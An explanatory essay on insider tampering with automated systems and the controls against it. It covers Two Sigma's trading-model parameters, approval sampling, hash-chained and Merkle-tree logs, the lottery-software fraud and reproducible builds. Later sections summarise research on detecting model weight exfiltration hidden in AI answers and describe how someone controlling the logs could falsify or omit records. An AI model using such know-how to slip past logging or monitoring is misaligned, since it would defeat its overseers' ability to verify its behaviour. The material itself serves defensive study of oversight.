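Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager, had approvals of this kind and still lost control of its trading models. *Hedge Fund Two Sigma Is Hit by Trading Scandal* (Zuckerman and Chung, 2023) describes the models as thousands of lines of code that take in data, predict prices and so determine trades. Such models can combine mathematical formulas with machine learning, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025). The changes at issue were much simpler because they involved only parameters.

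Two Sigma kept some of its models' parameters in a database, separate from the code. Staff had warned that many employees had unrestricted access to the database, according to an order by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), summarised in ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). Anyone with that access could change how an approved model behaved without changing the code that colleagues had reviewed.

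One of these settings, a decorrelation parameter, controlled how different a model's forecasts had to be from those of the firm's other models. A firm gains little from adding a model that makes the same predictions as its existing ones, and it may unknowingly bet twice on the same idea.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the software takes a new model's raw forecast and subtracts the other models' forecast, multiplied by a setting *d*:

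final forecast = raw forecast − *d* × other models' forecast

With *d* at 1, only the new model's own contribution remains. With *d* at 0, the software subtracts nothing.

| Stock | Other models' forecast | New model, raw | Final forecast, *d* = 1 | Final forecast, *d* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0% | +2.5% | +0.5% | +2.5% |
| B | +1.0% | +0.5% | −0.5% | +0.5% |
| C | −1.0% | −1.5% | −0.5% | −1.5% |
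| D | −2.0% | −1.5% | +0.5% | −1.5% |
| Correlation with other models | | | 0 | 0.95 |

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, from −1 to 1. Changing one digit raises the correlation from 0 to 0.95, so the new model's forecasts mostly match the others'. If the other models are good, the new model looks good too, and its designer may get the credit. If the firm adds the new forecast to the existing one, its combined forecast for stock A rises from 2.5% to 4.5%, and it may buy far more of the stock than its managers intended.

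### Tickets that nobody checked

According to the SEC's January 2025 order, Two Sigma employees raised the problem of open access to the database in March 2019, but the firm left the access unchanged. The unauthorised changes began in November 2021. After somebody accidentally overwrote parameters in 2022, the firm began requiring a ticket, a written request that leaves a record, for parameter changes. The unauthorised changes continued through these tickets because nobody checked the substance of the requests. By August 2023 the changes had affected 14 models.

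The ticket process was a good response to the accident that prompted it, because someone who has to write out a request is much less likely to overwrite a file by mistake. But a person who wants to make a harmful change can also file a request, and that request may describe the change accurately.

The SEC later put the harm to clients at $165 million or more, which Two Sigma repaid. The firm itself estimated that the harmed funds had done $170 million worse than they otherwise would have. It also told clients that other funds had gained $450 million. These included funds in which Two Sigma's executives and employees invested, as well as some open to clients. Overall, the firm's funds gained about $280 million, so anyone monitoring only the total would have had little reason to worry.

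Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties to settle the SEC's case over its controls.

### The case against Jian Wu

Zuckerman and Chung reported that Two Sigma's executives noticed the problem in summer 2023 because some of its models' forecasts were more correlated than they should have been. That led them to Jian Wu, a senior vice president who built models. The approval process played no part in the discovery, which came about 21 months after the first change. The firm found the tampering because it had a side effect that the firm happened to measure. Someone who had made a model slightly worse in a way unique to that model, without copying anything, would not have raised any correlations.

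On September 11, 2025, the SEC sued Wu and federal prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging him with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he told the firm his models were producing unique forecasts, although his changes had made them effectively replicate other models. According to the SEC's complaint, quoted in Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm*, he aimed to make the firm believe his models earned returns that its other models did not capture.

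In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that before an investment firm's models went live, a quant there tested them on data that misrepresented how they would perform. Prosecutors say he then changed parameters after the firm had approved and released the models, and made more changes to hide the earlier ones once the firm found out. He was paid about $23 million for 2022, up from $2.8 million the year before. Prosecutors call his 2022 pay inflated, but their announcement gives no estimate of what he would have earned without the changes.

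Wu was a fugitive when the charges became public, and no court has tested them. He gave his fullest defence in December 2023, when he asked a New York court to make Two Sigma identify the people who had spoken to investors and journalists about him. Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Researcher Fights Hedge Fund Over Blame for US$170 Mil Loss* quotes his claim that changing models without approval was "a regular and common practice" among researchers and engineers. He said they did it to fix technical problems, update data or improve efficiency, and that no formal policy required approval. He also said another group decided which models to use and how much weight to give them, and blamed the losses on that group's decisions and the firm's "abysmally weak controls". Two Sigma called his planned defamation claim frivolous. It had told clients that the changes were intentional misconduct and broke its internal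 procedures.

The SEC's findings against the firm support part of this defence. If many people could edit the database freely for years, some of them probably did so for ordinary reasons, and a researcher could have taken that as permission. The tickets may also help Wu, since he could point to a process that let his requests through. He also blamed the missing policy on a feud between Two Sigma's founders. The firm had disclosed in March 2023 that its management committee could not agree on a number of topics, although that doesn't show the feud delayed this repair.

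But common practice is a much weaker defense against the charge of deception. The group that set the weights relied on what it believed about each model, and the SEC alleges that Wu misled the firm about the models. A habit of making quick repairs also wouldn't explain an attempt to cover up earlier edits. If the allegations are true, Wu hid the changes from people who were entitled to know about them, whether or not a written rule forbade the changes.

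### The arithmetic of a nominal check

A firm can have a second person click "approve" on every ticket and still examine very few of them. Suppose reviewers give real scrutiny to 5% of tickets, chosen at random, and wave the rest through. A bad change then has a 95% chance of passing. If an insider submits 14 bad changes separately, the chance that all of them pass is

0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49

or about 49%.

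| Tickets given real scrutiny | One bad change passes | All 14 pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 95% | 49% |
| 10% | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 80% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 1 in 16,000 |

This assumes that a reviewer who looks properly always recognises a bad change. If reviewers miss half of the bad changes they examine, a 5% rate works like a 2.5% rate, and all 14 changes pass about 70% of the time. The table also isn't an estimate of Wu's chances, because 14 is the number of models, not tickets, and some of the changes came before the firm had tickets. According to the SEC's account, the tickets belonged in the table's top row.

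Even a modest rate of random scrutiny can help against an insider who keeps submitting changes, because one discovery should lead the firm to re-examine everything that person has submitted. At 5%, however, the insider gets 19 changes in on average for each one that a reviewer examines. An insider who puts all 14 changes into one ticket has a 95% chance of getting them through, as does someone who needs only one change, such as a court official who wants a particular judge for a particular case.

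Choosing which tickets to review by their consequences works much better than sampling at random, for the same effort. Say a firm handles 1,000 tickets a year, and 50 of them alter a setting that affects live forecasts. A random 5% sample would require 50 reviews and include two or three of those tickets. Reviewing all 50 takes the same number of reviews, and the insider would face a real review every time they tried to alter such a setting. The software should select tickets by the settings they would alter, not by their descriptions, because an insider could describe the change as routine maintenance.

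### What the second person needs

The reviewer has to be independent of the person asking. At Practice Fusion, the chief medical officer who approved the opioid options worked for a company that would profit from the approval. At Two Sigma, a colleague who had helped build one of Wu's models might have known it best, but would also have had a reason to want it to look good.

The reviewer also needs enough information to judge the effect of a change. "Set *d* from 1 to 0" fully describes the edit in the example above but would mean little to an engineer who doesn't build trading models. If the ticket also showed that the correlation would rise from 0 to 0.95, the reviewer would know to ask why. The firm's own software should produce those figures, using data that the requester did not pick. Otherwise the reviewer may be relying on a misleading test, as prosecutors say happened when Two Sigma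 first approved Wu's models. Similarly, a second person asked to approve a maximum donor age of eight at the Houston transplant hospital would need to see the patient's chart and the number of donors the new limit would exclude. Confirming that the surgeon meant to type eight would only rule out a typing error.

Approval has to cover parameters as well as code. One person close to the situation told Zuckerman and Chung that Wu had changed only how the models were calibrated, not the models themselves, and the reporters could not establish whether the firm had a policy against unauthorised calibration. The distinction is a poor basis for deciding what to review, since a calibration can turn an original model into a copy. Aaron Brown, an industry veteran who had no knowledge of the case, told them that well-run firms require disclosure and approval for changes to both models and calibrations.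 FINOS's *Unauthorised Change*, part of a set of controls for financial firms, likewise classifies configuration changes made outside version control as unauthorised. A chatbot company that reviews only its system prompt file leaves a similar gap, as with Grok in July 2025.

Every approval system needs a way to act fast in an emergency, but insiders can abuse that exception. Texas A&M allows a change to code without the usual second review in an emergency, but then requires managers to review it promptly. Without that later review, an insider could avoid scrutiny by calling a change urgent. By Platformer's account, the alleged boost to Elon Musk's posts began with an urgent request to engineers at 2:36 a.m. An organisation could let one engineer act alone, record the action automatically, and have the software undo the change after a day unless a second person has approved it. This would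 barely hinder an engineer fixing a real fault. xAI said the unauthorised edit to Grok in May 2025 circumvented its review process. If the person responsible had used an emergency route like this, the software would have undone the edit after a day unless someone else had approved it. The time limit would not have helped if that person had bypassed the software's controls altogether.

### How US banks choose their challengers

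On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. It is for banks, so it would not have applied to Two Sigma, but it describes the second person more fully than the software standards do.

The guidance asks for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. Software rules often don't require reviewers to have that standing, so a junior reviewer may object to a bad change and a senior colleague may release it anyway.

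Experts should generally validate a model before the bank first uses it. If an urgent need prevents this, the bank should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely until validation is done. This procedure is more careful than a simple override.

The guidance would help less with tampering after approval, which prosecutors allege happened at Two Sigma. Its section on governance covers roles, inventories of models and documentation, but not who may edit the parameters of a live model. The timing of validation can depend on how often and how much a model changes, so each bank has to decide whether a new parameter value is a big enough change to require validation. A bank could therefore have a thorough validation team and still not restrict who can edit the database where the parameters are stored.

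Several of the systems described above would also fall outside the guidance, even if a bank ran them. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, which rules out the benefit office's list of points and the program that assigns judges. A footnote excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks on its own. The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, so a change that harmed customers but earned the bank money could be overlooked unless it also exposed the bank to legal trouble.

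The 2026 revision loosened the rules. Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, notes that the 2011 text had no size threshold, whereas regulators expect the new one to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the new text, regulators will not criticise banks for failing to follow it, though they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. In 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had already clarified that its guidance did not require smaller banks to validate models every year. There is a reasonable case for looser rules, because a small bank with a few simple models gains little from annual validation, and reviewers with too many routine approvals may start approving things without checking them properly. But a bank that neglects independent review is now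 less likely to be criticised by its examiners before something goes wrong.

Regulators have begun to deal separately with newer AI. The OCC said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it and its partners planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Another OCC document (2026) gives examiners a framework for judging how banks use what it calls "Super Intelligence" in work such as credit decisions and fraud detection. Its headings include human control, extensions to model risk management, and independent challenge. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own version. According to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), their umbrella group published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. An examiner could test for the weakness seen at Two Sigma by asking for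 a list of everyone able to edit a live model's settings, then picking ten recent edits and asking each approver what the change did.

### Collusion and orders from above

Separation of duties works only if the second person isn't part of the scheme. In Zhengzhou, a department head and his deputy decided together to turn depositors' health codes red, and three other people carried out the order. A rule requiring two approvals would not have stopped them, because the two officials could have supplied both.

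Collusion is still harder than acting alone, because the insider has to approach someone, and a colleague who refuses becomes a witness. Choosing the reviewer at random makes it harder again, provided the insider can't keep trying. Suppose one of 20 possible reviewers will approve anything. An insider who can withdraw and resubmit a request has a 5% chance of drawing that reviewer each time, and a better than even chance within 14 attempts. As with litigants who refile a case to get a different judge, the organisation has to keep a record of withdrawn requests or send resubmitted ones back to the first reviewer.

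Orders from above are a harder problem, because nobody needs to deceive the approver. When ICE removed "release" from its risk tool, a second official could have checked that the new version did what the agency's leaders wanted, and approved it. A subordinate who objected would have had to refuse an order from the people who controlled their career. The bank guidance emphasizes independence and standing, but even it relies on experts whom the bank's leaders or their delegates can appoint and replace.

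An approver outside the organisation has less to lose by refusing. Practice Fusion's settlement required outside approval, but only for new sponsored alerts. This requirement would have been a serious obstacle to the deal with Purdue, but it came too late to stop the opioid alert. A company that wanted to avoid outside review would have an incentive to describe a sponsored alert as its own idea and hide the payment.

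## Can a change log be trusted when insiders keep it?

If an insider gets a bad change past the approvers, or avoids them, investigators need a reliable record of what changed. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank has to find out which model, prompt and settings were in use during that conversation, and who approved them. In many organisations, those facts are scattered across configuration files, email threads and several software tools.

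A better log has one complete entry for each change. If somebody lowered the investigation threshold at the imaginary benefit office, the entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Monday, March 2, 2026, 09:14 |
| Person | Programmer, from her own account |
| Component | Settings file |
| Hash before | 3f9a… |
| Hash after | c27e… |
| Reason | Lower the threshold from 60 to 50 to use spare investigators |
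| Approver | Head of investigations |

The hashes let an auditor match a saved copy of the file to the period when the office used it. They also expose some unlogged changes, because the hash after one logged change should equal the hash before the next change to the same file. If the two differ, someone edited the file in between. An insider could evade this check by undoing the unlogged edit before the next logged change.

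The log has to cover much more than the weights. Ojewale and colleagues include prompts, safety filters, the settings that control how a model selects words, and a record of who can modify the live system and any exceptions that managers grant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, add changes to the store from which servers fetch their models and to the settings that determine which model file a server loads. An insider who points a server at a different file changes the model without touching the approved weights.

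### Chaining the entries together

An ordinary log is a file or a database table that an administrator can usually edit. An administrator who lowered the threshold on Monday and restored it on Friday could delete both entries and renumber the rest, and a digital file can be changed without leaving a trace. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, contrast such records with a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages are hard to remove without leaving evidence.

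Their remedy was to link the records, much as Git links the versions of a file. In a change log, every entry would contain the previous entry's hash:

hash of entry *n* = H(contents of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

where H is a method such as SHA-256. Suppose the benefit office's log has four entries:

1. Friday: new address form installed
2. Monday: threshold lowered from 60 to 50
3. Wednesday: spelling corrected in a letter
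4. Friday: threshold raised from 50 to 60

If the administrator deletes entry 2, entry 3 still contains a hash that matches nothing in the log. Anyone who recomputes the hashes in order will find the mismatch.

But the administrator can recompute the hashes too. In a fraction of a second, a computer can delete entries 2 and 4 for him, put entry 1's hash into entry 3 and calculate a new hash for entry 3, which leaves a consistent log of two entries. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small program that checks a log by replaying its chain from a fixed starting value. This forged log would pass, and so would a log missing its newest entries. The researchers mention signatures and outside time-stamping services as ways to strengthen the chain, and some such addition is essential against an administrator with full control.

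Haber and Stornetta knew about this weakness when they designed a time-stamping service that its customers would not have to trust. The one remaining fraud they identified was a fake chain long enough to exhaust anyone checking it. Customers kept their own linked certificates, so a sceptic could contact the next customer in the sequence, then the one after that, and the forger would have needed all of them to cooperate.

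The benefit office has no such customers, but it can give the latest hash to an outsider. If an auditor receives the hash of entry 4 on Friday evening, the administrator can no longer produce a shorter log that ends in the same hash. The company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's scheme since 1995 and prints its current hash in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). If Surety rewrote an old record, its hashes would no longer match those printed in the newspapers that libraries keep.

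### From a chain to a tree

A chain is slow to check because the auditor has to go through every entry between the one she is checking and the hash she holds. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 paper *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* estimated that proving one event belonged to a chained log of 80 million could take 800 megabytes of data. Their design needed 3 kilobytes. It builds on the Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one remains. For the benefit office's four entries, the tree looks like this.

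```
             top
           /     \
        h12       h34
       /   \     /   \
     h1    h2   h3    h4
     |     |    |     |
  entry1 entry2 entry3 entry4
```

Here h1 is the hash of entry 1, h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 together, and the top hash combines h12 and h34. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the top one.

Suppose an auditor holds only the top hash, and the office wants to prove to her that entry 2 is in the log. The office sends her entry 2, h1 and h34. She hashes entry 2 to get h2, combines it with h1 to get h12, and combines that with h34. If the result equals her top hash, she knows that entry 2 was in the log when the office produced that hash, without having seen any other entry.

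The proof for four entries takes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. The proof for a log of a million entries therefore takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

The tree also makes it easy to prove that nobody has changed or removed earlier entries. If the office adds three more entries, it can send the auditor a single hash that covers all three. She combines it with her old top hash and should get the new top hash. An administrator who had removed entry 2 in the meantime could not find a hash that makes this work. For other log sizes the proof is a little longer, but *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives a limit that works out to 21 hashes for a million entries.

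These proofs help much less when the auditor doesn't yet know what she is looking for. She can ask for proof of entry 2 only if she already has the entry or knows its place in the log. To discover that somebody lowered the threshold, she or a colleague has to read the entries.

### Who should hold the top hash?

The top hash protects the log only once somebody outside has received it. If the office sends it out every Sunday night, the administrator can lower the threshold on Monday, restore it on Friday and erase both entries on Saturday. Crosby and Wallach close this gap by having the log return a signed top hash after every new entry. Whoever submitted the entry immediately passes that hash to the auditors, and can't later help the administrator remove the entry.

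Sending outsiders a full copy of the log would also work, but an anti-fraud office may not want them to have its threshold. A top hash doesn't reveal the threshold, and it still commits the office to one version of the log, which the office can show to a court if a claimant appeals.

A dishonest office could keep two logs and give the auditor the top hash of one and the court the top hash of the other. Each log would pass every test if checked alone. To detect this, the recipients have to compare their hashes, or the office has to publish a top hash where everyone sees the same one, as Surety does.

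The largest working system of this kind is Certificate Transparency, which protects website certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that an encryption key belongs to a particular website, and browsers trust it if it comes from a recognised certification authority. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. Authorities now submit their certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees, and each log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), many browsers reject a certificate unless it has been recorded in at least two logs. Website operators can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

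*Right to History* (2026) reports that the system now protects billions of certificates and that engineers have adapted it to encryption keys and software modules. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a similar log for government agencies that use AI to assess grant applications.

Certificate Transparency depends heavily on browsers. Most visitors' browsers reject certificates that aren't logged, which gives authorities a strong reason to log them. But when a company changes a chatbot's prompt without logging it, the user's device can't detect the change and isn't set up to reject the answer.

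### One ledger for models and one for answers

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) sketches how an AI company could apply these methods to its models. The paper focuses on an attacker who steals a model's weights by hiding them in its answers, but the records it proposes would also help to detect tampering.

The company would keep two Merkle trees. A "model ledger" would have an entry for each checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights), and an "inference ledger" would have an entry for each record of the model's inputs and outputs. Whenever the server loaded a model, it would compute the model's hash and look for it in the model ledger. It would not find the hash of a secretly altered model unless the insider also had the authority to register that model.

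The second ledger might be even more useful against changes to prompts. If each record contained everything the model received, it would include instructions that other software had added. xAI blamed such instructions for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, and they were not in its published prompts.

In the sketch, a trusted logging device signs the hashes. Other systems store the hashes they encounter and later check that the ledgers still contain them, so an attacker would have to compromise many systems at once. This protects well against a lone engineer but less well against executives, because all those systems could belong to the same company. In the sketch, the server that runs the model also checks the hashes. A separate machine would be safer, because the paper's attacker may control that server.

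Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme assumes the company logs every message correctly. An attacker who controls the logging could leave out some messages, or record the answer the approved model would have given while sending the user a different one. Merkle trees don't help with either trick, since they preserve whatever is recorded, true or false. Users could catch the second trick by requesting proof that the ledger contains the answer they received, but the company would have to allow such requests and users would have to make them.

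### Complete logs of bad changes

Even an honest log only shows that a change happened and who approved it. At Practice Fusion, a complete log would have accurately recorded that the chief medical officer approved the opioid options. Two Sigma's tickets recorded changes that nobody examined. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which describes a way to reliably store records of AI policy decisions, cautions that logging can support oversight but doesn't meet an organisation's oversight obligations by itself.

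Some changes never reach the log. For example, a log that covers only a chatbot's prompt file will miss an edit to the code that feeds text to the chatbot. An institution can reduce this risk by configuring its servers to reject any component whose hash is not in the log, much as some browsers reject certificates that are missing from public logs. Checking that the running system matches its approved version is a separate problem.

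Somebody also has to read the log. In September 2025, Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, found out that a Croatian certification authority, Fina, had issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's addresses without permission. Fina said it had made them for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. The certificates had been appearing in the public logs since February 2024. Cloudflare runs some of those logs and sells customers alerts about suspicious certificates, but it wrote that it had failed three times: its system did not raise alerts for this type of address, it had too many certificates to review by hand, and it had not switched on alerts for all its own names.

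Outsiders spotted the certificates and posted about them online. Cloudflare's staff misjudged the first two reports they received and responded to a third on a public mailing list. Those outsiders would not have seen an internal change log.

Reading a random sample of entries, like reviewing a random sample of tickets, would probably miss a single bad entry in a long log. Sampling works better when bad items are more common. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that if 1% of messages are suspicious, about 460 random picks give a 99% chance of including at least one. Software can help by flagging, for example, every release that has no approval before it, but that rule would miss a bad change that the approver passed without proper scrutiny.

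### How do organisations notice insiders?

CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied insiders for decades, and its findings give little reason for confidence in change logs. In a 2008 paper on insiders who abused programming skills, CERT described organisations that had tools to log changes to critical software, but either the tools allowed a release without a second person's approval or nobody audited the logs for unauthorised changes.

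An earlier study by CERT and the US Secret Service examined 49 incidents of computer sabotage. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Secret Service, CERT Analyze Insider Computer Sabotage* (2005), 80% of the saboteurs had behaved unusually at work beforehand. This suggests that managers and colleagues could sometimes notice trouble before any software does, but unusual behavior alone would be a poor warning sign. If a firm of 1,000 people had one saboteur, and 5% of the innocent employees also behaved oddly in a given year, about 50 innocent people would come under suspicion.

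43% of these saboteurs had authorised access when they attacked. Most were former employees, often with a grudge, and closing their accounts properly would have stopped many of them. Someone who wants revenge may also want the damage to be obvious. The officials and engineers described so far mostly had current access and wanted the system to keep running, so they are more like the insiders in CERT's fraud cases.

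In slides on 116 insider cases, 44 of which involved fraud, Carnegie Mellon University (2006) described the typical fraudster as a current employee who used their own password and only legitimate commands during working hours. A change log would have shown an authorised person doing ordinary work. Organisations typically detected the fraud through a system irregularity or by non-technical means. After analysing 450 cases, Dawn Cappelli, who led CERT's insider research, told eWEEK that "you can't detect it with technology alone".

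All of these figures come from cases where the insider was caught. If careful insiders escape notice more often, the studies overstate how odd insiders look and how often they are caught.

In several of the earlier cases, too, the first sign of trouble was an odd result rather than a log entry. Logs were more useful once somebody had a suspicion. In Houston, federal inspectors could list the old and new donor limits for changes going back to 2018, so the database evidently kept some history. Without that history, the surgeon's explanation would have been much harder to test.

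### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some logging for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. Article 12 covers what the provider, usually the developer or seller, has to build. Ojewale and colleagues describe the aim as letting regulators verify that a system operated as intended. MCP Blog's *EU AI Act Article 12 Delay* (2026) explains that logging has to be automatic, continue throughout the system's lifetime and cover three categories of events: "risk and modification", monitoring by the provider, and monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

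The Act covers configuration changes only indirectly. Article 12 does not list them, and its first category covers only events that help identify a risk or a "substantial modification". That term roughly means a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Replacing the model would often qualify, but moving a threshold from 60 to 50 might not, particularly if the provider had always meant customers to adjust it. The article also does not require logs to record who made a change, why, or who approved it, and it does not require hash chains or outside copies. A provider could therefore comply and still let an administrator edit its logs.

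None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that came into force six days earlier, delayed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. AI inside products already covered by EU safety law has until August 2, 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that systems already on the market get a grace period, which generally lasts until their design changes significantly. This gives operators a reason to describe a big change as a small one.

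Even then, the duty would not cover many of the systems discussed here. The Act isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't apply to the benefit office's list of points, and a general chatbot is not high-risk merely because millions of people use it. European standards bodies are still writing the technical details for the systems that do qualify. Providers who follow the finished standards will be presumed to comply, so a standard that required tamper-evident logs and a record of every configuration change could supply much of what Article 12 leaves out.

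## How can an institution show that the system running is the one it approved?

Eddie Tipton was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which runs games for lotteries in more than 30 US states. He also wrote the software for the computers that drew the winning numbers, and included code that made the draws predictable on a few evenings a year. According to the Fayette County Record's *Tipton Lottery Case*, he and his associates collected $2.2 million in jackpots. The scheme is usually called the Hot Lotto fraud, after the game whose $16.5 million jackpot he won in 2010 but never managed to claim.

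In an honest draw, a Geiger counter reading supplied an unpredictable starting number, or seed, according to a New York Times account reprinted in Artful Living. A standard program then turned the seed into lottery numbers. The same seed always gives the same numbers, so anyone who knows the seed can work out the result. Tipton's code substituted a predictable seed when a draw took place after 8 p.m. on a Wednesday or Saturday that was also the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year. For the Hot Lotto draw of December 29, 2010, this cut the number of possible results from 10,939,383 to a few hundred. A player with 300 ordinary tickets would have had about one chance in 36,000 of winning that jackpot, but someone with Tipton's list of possible results could buy every combination on it.

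In July 2015 an Iowa jury convicted Tipton of fraud although nobody had found the code. The prosecutor, Rob Sand, suggested that Tipton might have used a malicious program that deleted itself afterwards, which the defence ridiculed as "magic software". Investigators could not check this because almost every draw computer they located had been wiped when it went out of service, as Sand recalled in A&E's *The Hot Lotto Scandal* (2022).

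Wisconsin had retired three of its machines in 2013 and locked them away with their drives intact. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016) describes how analysts found an altered file on them, recreated the conditions of four past draws that met Tipton's rule, and got the original winning numbers each time. One of those sets, 7-10-35-38-45-49, had won a $2 million jackpot for Tipton's friend Robert Rhodes in December 2007.

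### What had the lottery's auditors approved?

The association normally sent the code for new machines to an outside laboratory before a lottery used them. According to the complaint, the altered file was not the one the association had submitted. The Associated Press report *Code let lottery vendor predict winning numbers, police say* and the ABA Journal add that the code was installed after the audit. A Wisconsin lottery employee told investigators that Tipton had been involved in updating the machines' software in late 2007, before Rhodes won.

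Rhodes gave a different version when he agreed to talk to investigators. According to him, Tipton said he had compiled the code on camera while an outside auditor watched online, and had still put in his own file, which had the same size and checksum as the legitimate one. Tipton said he inserted the code only once, and that machines containing it went out around the country after the laboratory had approved it. That could mean the laboratory approved a version with his lines in it. The forensic comparison counts against this reading. However, the complaint refers at one point to code that "would have been submitted", so the analysts may have inferred what the laboratory received.

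Whether comparing hashes would have caught Tipton depends on which account is right. If he replaced the file after the audit, Wisconsin could have caught him in minutes by hashing the file on its machines and comparing the result with a hash from the laboratory. If Rhodes is right about the checksum, the type of checksum matters. Simple checksums are designed to catch accidental damage, and a programmer can add a few bytes to a file to give it any checksum he likes. Even MD5, which was widely used at the time, would have been a poor choice, because researchers had shown in 2004 how to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, and Tipton was in a position to write both. SHA-256 has no known weakness of this kind.

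If the laboratory approved a version that already contained Tipton's code, the hashes would have matched and the tampered software would have passed the check.

Someone other than Tipton also needed to compare the hashes, because he had written the software, sometimes had remote access to Wisconsin's machines, and was the person others would have asked about a mismatch. A safe check would have used a hash obtained directly from the laboratory and a separate computer to read the drive.

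Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017 and was sentenced to up to 25 years. He told the court that his code "allowed me to understand or technically predict winning numbers", according to KHAK's *Iowa Man Who Frauded Lotteries in 6 States, Blows His Parole Opportunity*. He later sued, claiming that he had been pressured into the plea. By then the Iowa Supreme Court had ruled that the tampering charge from his first trial came too late, which can easily happen when code stays hidden for a decade. The limit was three years, and the state had not investigated diligently enough to earn an extension, according to Justia's *State v. Tipton*.

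### The manifest and the check at loading

An institution can do better with a manifest, a signed list of the system's approved components and their hashes. The imaginary benefit office's manifest would cover the program, the rules file and the settings file. When the server starts, a small program called a loader hashes each file, checks the hash against the manifest and blocks any file that doesn't match. Phones and game consoles have worked roughly this way for years.

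The same method works for a language model. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the resulting list. Anyone who downloads the model can check that the weights are the ones the developer signed.

An engineer who alone holds the signing key can alter a file and sign a new manifest to match. The office should therefore require two people to sign each manifest, or record it in a log and have outsiders hold hashes of the log. The check at loading also works only if nobody has altered the loader, and Tipton could have written a loader that always reported a match.

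Files can also change after the check. At Two Sigma, an employee could have changed a model's behaviour by editing the parameter database after a loader had confirmed every code file. To detect such an edit, the firm would have to put the parameters in a signed file or have the software check a signature each time it reads a parameter.

### Rebuilding the program from its source

Reviewers read source code, but computers run machine code, which a program called a compiler produces from the source. A matching hash shows that the server has the approved machine code, but not that this machine code came from the source the reviewers read.

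A reproducible build fills this gap. The developer publishes the source code and the exact versions of the build tools, or gives them to several auditors. Each party compiles the program on its own computer and hashes the result. If the hashes match the one in the manifest, the machine code came from that source, unless all the parties used tools with the same hidden fault. Most software needs some changes before the hashes will match, because compilers often write the date, the name of a folder or a randomly ordered list into their output. The Debian project, which makes a free operating system, has spent more than a decade removing such differences and can now reproduce the great majority of its packages.

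In the lottery case, an independent build would have been a much better check than watching Tipton compile the code on camera. The laboratory would have produced its own file, and any file he slipped in would have differed from it. An independent build would not have helped if his lines were in the source, because somebody would have had to read and understand them there. The lines were not well hidden, and the analysts' summary of the malicious part ran to 21 lines.

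Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a deeper problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see this change, so the attacker also makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker can then delete both changes from the source. The source code of both programs is now clean, but anyone who compiles it with the altered compiler gets a login program that accepts the secret password and a compiler that inserts the same changes again. When the lottery fraud came to light, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Hacking Lottery Machines* (2016) cited Thompson's argument as a reason to vote with pencil and paper.

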